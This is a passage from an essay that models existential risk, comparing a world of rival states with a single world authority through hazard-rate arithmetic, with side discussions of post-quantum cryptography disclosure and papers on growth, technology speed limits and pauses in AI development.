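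Officials faced Szilard's dilemma from the easy nukes story, since attackers can learn even from a vague warning that there is something to find. But unlike Szilard, they already had replacements available, so they could tell everyone to switch without explaining exactly what was wrong with the old systems.

Those replacements are a good example of differential technological development and, in Tabarrok's terms, of an antidote drawn early. In 2016 the US standards agency, NIST, opened a public competition for systems that could withstand quantum computers, long before anyone was expected to have one powerful enough to break the existing systems. NIST published the first standards in 2024.

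The replacement standards could turn out to be flawed too. On 30 November Anthropic published a new quantum attack on certain problems involving lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The main new standards also rely on lattices, but a panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack does not break them. The panel expects the attack to improve, and it advised people to continue switching to the new standards. NIST had already chosen a backup based on different mathematics in 2025, so that one discovery would be less likely to defeat every replacement. Engineers can also combine an old system with a new one so that an attacker has to break both.

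Replacing weak cryptography takes much longer than discovering its weaknesses. Before these findings, British guidance gave organisations until 2035 to finish switching. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in hacking. If the gap is similar in cryptography, other people could find the same weaknesses years before everyone is protected. Spies can also store encrypted messages now and read them later, and switching later won't protect those messages.

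The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

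The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Past cases support both points. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years, until its tool for exploiting the flaw leaked in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it by June, when the NotPetya attack used the flaw to spread. Outside researchers also find mistakes that official reviewers miss. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, at a Belgian university, broke a candidate in NIST's competition that had been under public review for almost five years. Their attack took about an hour on an ordinary computer.

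A short pause might still make sense if one discovery could expose everyone before they had any replacement, but officials have described a different situation. Even a much worse failure of cryptography would probably cause theft, forged updates and long service interruptions, and would fall well short of halving world GDP for a decade. Banks could send secret keys by courier, at great expense, while engineers replaced the broken systems.

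## When does each risk dominate?

People could recover from a failure of cryptography, but not from a germ that killed everyone or a world government that nobody could ever remove. A world of rivals risks extinction every century, while much of the risk of a singleton comes at the start, when its founders decide who will hold power and on what terms. Simple arithmetic shows when the repeated risk is worse than the large single one.

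### The comparison

Let a catastrophe be any event that devastates civilization in Bostrom's sense, or that lets one rival conquer all the others for good. The comparison needs two symbols for a world of rivals:

- **h** is the hazard rate, here the chance of a catastrophe in a given century if no terminal error has happened before it.
- **f** is the share of catastrophes that are terminal errors.

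The chance of a terminal error in a century is f × h, and the chance of avoiding one is 1 − f × h. If h₁ is the hazard in the coming century, h₂ in the century after it, and so on, the chance that pluralism avoids a terminal error for n centuries is:

(1 − f × h₁) × (1 − f × h₂) × … × (1 − f × hₙ)

A singleton needs three more symbols:

- **t** is the chance that the attempt to set it up causes a fatal war.
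- **s** is the chance that it becomes permanent misrule.
- **R** is its own long-run survival, meaning the chance that it avoids extinction for as long as the comparison lasts.

Its chance of a good outcome is (1 − t)(1 − s)R, where t is the risk of fatal war, s is the risk of permanent misrule and R is the chance of survival. If t is 5%, s is 20% and R is 90%, the chance of a good outcome is about 68%.

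### A constant danger and a shrinking one

If every catastrophe is terminal (f = 1) and the hazard stays at 10% a century, a world of rivals has a 35% chance of lasting ten centuries and a 0.5% chance of lasting fifty. Almost any singleton eventually does better. Even one with a 1% chance of a good outcome would be ahead after 44 centuries if it faced no further danger.

If the hazard instead starts at 10% in the first century and halves each century after that, the rivals have about an 81% chance of surviving for ever. A singleton that could be set up without any risk of war (t = 0) and would never go extinct (R = 1) does better only if s is below 19%. If setting it up carried a 10% risk of fatal war, s would have to be below 10%.

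Between these two cases, the exact speed of the decline matters a great deal.

| How the hazard changes | Survival after 10 centuries | After 50 centuries | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 35% | 0.5% | 0 |
| Is 10% divided by the number of the century (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% …) | 74% | 63% | 0 |
| Halves every ten centuries | 46% | 23% | 22% |
| Halves every century | 81% | 81% | 81% |

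In the second row, the rivals are certain to be destroyed eventually even though the hazard falls towards zero, because the yearly risks add up without limit. But the rivals would still have a 24% chance of surviving a million centuries. The second row is therefore preferable to the third for someone who cares about the next few thousand years, but not for someone who cares about all of time.

Caplan's guess for s in a world with only one country is 25%. At that value, an otherwise perfect singleton would do better than the rivals within three centuries if the hazard stayed constant, but never if it halved every century.

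A singleton has to solve the same problem. If its hazard stayed at 1% a century, R would be 61% after fifty centuries but under 1% after 460. It would still do better than rivals facing a constant 10%, but neither would last for ever.

The choice of time horizon also matters. If rivals face a constant 10% hazard per century and a singleton has a 50% chance of a good outcome, the singleton looks better after ten centuries, by 50% to 35%. But the rivals would have had an average of 5.9 good centuries out of those ten, and the singleton only five, because a singleton that goes wrong may do so at once. The singleton's average overtakes the rivals' only in the fourteenth century. Deutsch told Patel, in a discussion of personal goals, that people who let a fifty-year goal determine what they do now may not find out that the goal was wrong until it is too late. A world authority justified by its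 results in the year 3400 would have this problem on a much larger scale.

### Why should the danger shrink?

Many people who worry about extinction hope that the present is a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will end if humanity survives it. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022) points out in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that a high estimate of the danger tends to weaken the case for reducing it. If the hazard stays at 10% a century, people can expect about nine more centuries on average, and making the coming century perfectly safe would add only one. If the hazard starts at 10% but halves each century, making the first century safe raises the chance of surviving forever from 81% to 90%. Temporary protection is therefore worth much more if the danger is also temporary.

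Deutsch's picture of the future is close to the last row of the table. According to the forum post *misc raw responses to a tract of Critical Rationalism*, which comments on one of his talks, he would rather have an endless series of new risks, shrinking fast enough for their total to stay finite, than a world in which no new risks appeared. The post calls the idea interesting but doubts that the two societies would look very different in practice. The society with new risks would, at least, still be making discoveries.

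His claim that each white ball removes some black ones would explain why the danger falls, but not how fast. If every discovery removed a smaller share of the remaining danger than the one before, the total might still grow without limit. He also doesn't think progress is guaranteed. He told Patel that people's unlimited horizons do not ensure that they "won't start declining tomorrow".

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) describe a mechanism that could make the danger fall at a definite rate. They argue that safety is a luxury. Poor people gain so much from new technology that they accept its dangers. As people get richer, they value extra purchases less and have more to lose by dying, so they become willing to give up more for safety. The danger would then rise at first and fall later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve,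 after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality follows a similar path as countries develop.

In their model, a planner decides how much of what people could consume they should give up to reduce the risk. The yearly hazard is proportional to:

A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people enjoy, and α and β measure how strongly each affects the hazard. In their simulation α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling A doubles the hazard and halving x cuts it to a quarter. If technology doubles and people spend the entire gain on safety, x halves, so they consume as much as before and face half the hazard.

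Whether the hazard falls fast enough also depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls by a steady percentage each year, and people may survive forever. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls only in inverse proportion to the time that has passed, as in the second row of the table, and catastrophe is certain in the end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, in line with macroeconomists' estimates.

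The simulation sets today's hazard at about 0.1% a year, a figure often quoted from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics. That is nearly 10% a century. The hazard rises for about another 25 years and then declines, eventually halving about every 170 years. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. If that were right, a singleton without any risk of war or extinction would need an s below 35% to do better.

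### What the growth model assumes

This model assumes a planner who acts for everybody, which no one does in a world of rivals. A country with 1% of the world's people that cared only about them would count only 1% of the loss if everyone died, and would spend far too little on safety however rich it became. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could stop the hazard from falling. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their result depends on good policy. So their model supports wealth combined with sensible regulation, but someone who doubts that rivals can regulate dangerous technology together could use it to argue for a singleton.

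The model also assumes that people can always buy safety. It requires β to be larger than α, because otherwise spending could stop the hazard from rising only if people gave up some of their existing consumption. Bostrom and his critics disagree mostly about whether this assumption holds. Wealth would not protect people from a germ that is cheap to make and that no vaccine, filter or police force can stop.

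In the first version of Aschenbrenner's model, from 2020, consumption was the source of the danger. Thorstad objected that technology is the more plausible source of the worst risks, as the summary *High risk, low reward* explains. The 2024 version partly addresses this objection, because better technology now raises the hazard directly. The hazard still falls only if wealth makes people willing to spend on safety and the spending works.

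### Is it safer to hurry?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue, in line with Deutsch's views, that faster progress can reduce risk. They use the term "state risk" for the danger from technologies, such as nuclear arsenals, that lasts as long as people have them. If people must pass through a dangerous stage to reach a safe one, going faster means spending less time in danger. In their simulation, a sudden jump of ten years in technology raises the chance of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Stopping technological progress for ever would be fatal, because any constant hazard above zero eventually destroys everyone. Going back to the technology of 1924 would only make people live through the nuclear standoffs again.

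This is a serious problem for a singleton that keeps the peace by freezing technology. Its R might fall to zero even if it keeps s low. It could avoid this only by getting rid of the dangerous technologies it already had, or by allowing enough research to find defences against them.

But drawing balls from an urn creates transition risk, which comes from taking each step rather than from staying in one place. If each new technology carries the same risk whenever people develop it, going faster changes when a disaster might happen but not how likely it is. If developing several at once makes accidents more likely, going faster increases the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the effect of speed on this kind of risk is ambiguous. Still, in the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, they find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily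 be high", because dangerous technologies already exist.

Faster technological progress can reduce risk only if safety measures keep pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective measures improve on a fixed schedule, regardless of growth. Speeding up only the dangerous technologies can then reduce the chance of long-run survival to zero. Bostrom's advice to speed up protective technologies and slow dangerous ones fits this example much better than a general call for faster progress.

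### Catastrophes with survivors

So far we have assumed that every catastrophe is terminal, which is far too pessimistic. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons as recoverable, and most people could survive a devastation as he defines it. The next table keeps the initial hazard of catastrophe at 10% a century but varies the share of catastrophes that are terminal.

| Share of catastrophes that are terminal (f) | Survival after 50 centuries if the hazard stays at 10% | Survival for ever if the hazard halves each century | Highest s at which a perfectly safe singleton still beats the halving hazard |
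|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% | 81% | 19% |
| 50% | 8% | 90% | 10% |
| 10% | 61% | 98% | 2% |
| 1% | 95% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

If only one catastrophe in ten is terminal, a singleton is much harder to justify. With a shrinking hazard, its chance of permanent misrule would have to be below 2%, and nobody designing a world government could honestly promise that.

The formula leaves out the possibility that survivors learn, as Deutsch expects them to. Suppose the hazard stays at 10% until a catastrophe happens, and survivors then remove the danger for good. Exactly one catastrophe will eventually happen, so the chance of surviving for ever is 1 − f, or 90% if one catastrophe in ten is terminal. If people needed two catastrophes to learn, it would be 81%. A fallibilist can therefore have hope even when the danger is constant, as long as people usually survive their mistakes and then correct them.

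They may not be able to, as in the easy nukes story. Survivors may also be poorer and more suspicious of one another, which would raise both h and f for the next catastrophe. Even if f is low, many people could die. At 10% a century, we should expect about five devastations in fifty centuries, each of which might kill more than a billion people at today's population. Someone could support strong controls to prevent those deaths even if humanity were sure to recover.

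The value of f also differs between the two regimes, because no other country can help if a singleton makes a terrible mistake. If a singleton had a 2% chance of catastrophe each century and could never recover, it would be more likely to destroy humanity than rivals who had a 10% chance but recovered nine times out of ten.

### How bad is permanent misrule?

If we count only good outcomes, permanent misrule scores the same as extinction. Many people would disagree, since life under a dull government that could never be changed would still be worth a good deal if people fell in love and raised children, while life under a government that tortured people forever would be worse than extinction.

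Let a good outcome be worth 1, extinction 0, and permanent misrule m. The expected value of a singleton is then:

(1 − t) × [(1 − s) × R + s × m]

For t = 0 and R = 1, the table shows how likely permanent misrule can be before the singleton becomes a worse choice than pluralism. It again assumes that every catastrophe among rivals is terminal and means extinction.

| Value of permanent misrule (m) | Highest acceptable s if the hazard halves each century | Highest acceptable s after 50 centuries at a constant 10% |
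|---|---|---|
| Half as good as a good outcome (0.5) | 37% | 100% |
| Worthless (0) | 19% | 99% |
| As bad as a good outcome is good (−1) | 9% | 50% |
| Ten times as bad as that (−10) | 1.7% | 9% |

So "almost any singleton wins in the long run" is true only for someone who thinks permanent misrule is no worse than extinction. Someone who thinks misrule could be ten times as bad as a good future is good may prefer even a constant hazard that almost certainly kills everyone to a singleton with a 10% chance of going wrong.

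A negative m would lower the value of pluralism as well as that of a singleton, because one of the rivals could use AI to conquer the others and misrule forever. A dangerous arms race between would-be conquerors might then be the worst choice.

A fallibilist has a particular reason to set m low. A government that seemed half as good as the best future might turn out to be much worse if its founders were as blind to some moral mistake as slaveholding societies were.

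### Rivals under shared controls

In a third regime, people can keep their independent governments but share a few controls on the most dangerous technologies, such as screening DNA orders. Let c be the share of the terminal risk that remains with the controls working, and e the chance that the controls grow into permanent misrule. The chance of a good outcome is then (1 − e) times the earlier product, with f × c × h in place of f × h.

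The controls raise the chance of surviving forever from 81% to 90% if f = 1, the hazard halves each century, and the controls remove half the risk (c = 0.5). They are worth having as long as e is below 10%. If e is 5%, the chance of a good outcome is 86%, and a singleton with no other faults would have to keep s below 14% to match it.

If the hazard stays at 10%, the same controls give a 60% chance of surviving ten centuries but only an 8% chance of surviving fifty. They postpone the disaster rather than prevent it, so they are useful mainly if people use the extra time to find a defence that makes the hazard fall.

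Narrow controls look best when most of the terminal risk comes from a few sources. Suppose that the 10% consists of an 8% chance of nuclear war, which is terminal one time in a hundred, and a 2% chance of a devastating germ attack, which is terminal half the time. Germ attacks then account for about 93% of the terminal risk, even though nuclear war is four times as likely. Controls that stopped nine in ten of these attacks would raise the chance of surviving fifty centuries from 58% to 91%, even if they did nothing about nuclear weapons.

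Rivals have to keep to the controls while competing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can each speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm's technology goes beyond what people know how to make safe. The firms can avoid this risk without a common ruler if both advance exactly as fast as safety does. But each firm earns more by developing further and loses money when its rival does, so each is tempted to go past the limit. The arrangement seems most promising with two or three developers who can watch each other and agree on the limit. It would be of little use with a thousand laboratories, any of which could misjudge the limit.

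### Waiting, and acting too late

People in a world of rivals have a reason to wait until they know more before building a singleton, because they can still build one later but may never be able to return to a world of rivals. Suppose they think that the hazard is equally likely to stay at 10% a century or to halve each century, that f = 1, and that a singleton would have a 60% chance of a good outcome.

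| Policy | Long-run chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|
| Never build a singleton | 41% |
| Build one now | 60% |
| Wait a century, learn which hazard is real, and build one only if it is constant | 68% |
| Wait a century, learn nothing, and build one anyway | 54% |

Waiting is the best policy only if people learn something while they wait and survive the wait. In this example, building at once would be better if the chance of a terminal error before people learned the truth were above about 35% in the dangerous world. In Bostrom's bad case of a few days' warning, the risk of waiting for proof would be far above that threshold.

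A quiet first century wouldn't tell people which world they were in, because the hazard in that century is 10% either way. Even after ten quiet centuries, the evidence would favour the shrinking hazard by only 81 to 35, or a little over two to one. People would learn more by studying causes, such as how many people could make a particular germ, how fast factories can produce a vaccine, and whether either number is improving. This is the kind of criticism Deutsch recommends, and people could do much of it within a decade.

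Waiting also gives people time to build protection. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) studies a regulator who limits how widely people use a new technology and adjusts the limit as evidence comes in. Going slowly lets the regulator learn whether the technology is harmful before everyone depends on it, and leaves time to write laws or develop remedies while the harm is still small. This approach is similar to Popper's piecemeal reform. It works for harms that grow with use, but does little against a technology that could kill everyone the first time somebody used it.

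*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in AI development. Its baseline scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues unpaced, with half the risk coming from having dangerous systems and half from advancing to more capable ones. During a pause, people stop advancing to more capable systems, but existing ones remain dangerous, though less so as safety research progresses. A year of that research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. If people did the whole year's research before facing any of the later danger, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 39%. The pause would then be worthwhile unless the risk of catastrophe during that year was about 59% or higher.

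These figures are assumptions, not measurements. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which uses the same 75%, sets the productivity of safety research to match someone's judgement of the risk. It also stresses that slower progress means more months at each dangerous level, so whether slowing down helps depends on how dangerous each level is and how much people learn while at it. If safety researchers learned very little in a year, a pause would mostly prolong the danger. If a rival kept working in secret, the pause might also give the rival the lead.

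### Are the numbers meaningless?

Deutsch would object to nearly every figure above, since he thinks the real probability of doom is "unknowable". In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Pinker replied that stating a number helps people avoid elementary mistakes, such as thinking an event more likely because they can picture it vividly. He also pointed to betting markets, where people whose numbers are badly wrong lose money.

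Pinker's defence works well for elections, but it can't show that anyone's estimate of h is any good, because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out. Deutsch is right on this point, and a government that adopted an s of 12% because an expert said so would be fooling itself.

The comparison is still useful without true values, because it shows what someone must believe to prefer one regime, and people can argue about those beliefs without agreeing on any percentages. Someone who thinks the danger will shrink quickly but still wants a singleton must be confident that permanent misrule is fairly unlikely. Someone who thinks the danger will never shrink but still wants rivals without controls must expect most catastrophes to leave survivors who learn, think misrule is worse than extinction, or care mainly about the next few centuries.

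Some of the conclusions don't depend on numerical estimates. If the chance of a terminal error never falls below some fixed level, one will eventually happen, whether that level is 10% or one in a million. This applies to singletons as well as rivals.

People also don't have to rely on a single estimate of the hazard. Suppose that f = 1 and people think a constant hazard is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1% a century. The right method is to calculate the chance of lasting fifty centuries in each case and then average the results, which gives 48%. Using the average hazard of about 5% would give only 7%. Admitting ignorance makes the long-run outlook much better here because there is an even chance that the hazard is only 0.1%.

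The formula also shows that a tiny risk of extinction cannot justify a larger risk of something just as bad. Deutsch complains that anyone who admits to a one-in-a-million chance of doom must then accept any sacrifice to avoid it, but that would follow only if the sacrifice carried no such risks. A world authority could start a fatal war or rule badly for ever, so the calculation must include t and s as well as h.

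People have to choose whether or not they can quantify the risks, and the table lists the conditions that would make each choice reasonable. If some conditions favor one choice and some favor the other, the size of each risk matters more than the number of conditions favoring each choice.

| Condition | Favours rivals with few controls | Favours rivals under narrow shared controls | Favours a singleton |
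|---|---|---|---|
| How the danger changes | It shrinks quickly without controls | It would shrink if people had more time to build defences | It stays high unless one authority can stop everyone |
| Survivors | Nearly every catastrophe leaves people who can prevent the next | A few known technologies cause most of the terminal risk | Most catastrophes would kill everyone |
| Who can commit a fatal act | Nobody, or a few actors who fear retaliation | Anyone who can get a material or machine that is easy to monitor | Millions of people using ordinary materials |
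| Warning time | Long enough to develop a defence after the danger appears | Long enough to tighten controls that already exist | Too short for anything except a system already running |
| Risk of war | Even a limited treaty might provoke one | States would accept a treaty but fight a world government | Nearly all states would join peacefully |
| Risk of permanent misrule | Even narrow controls would probably grow into it | It is high under a singleton but low under narrow controls | It is low even under a singleton |
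| Value of permanent misrule | Worse than extinction, and any shared control could lead to it | Worse than extinction, but narrow controls are unlikely to lead to it | Still fairly good, or at least better than extinction |
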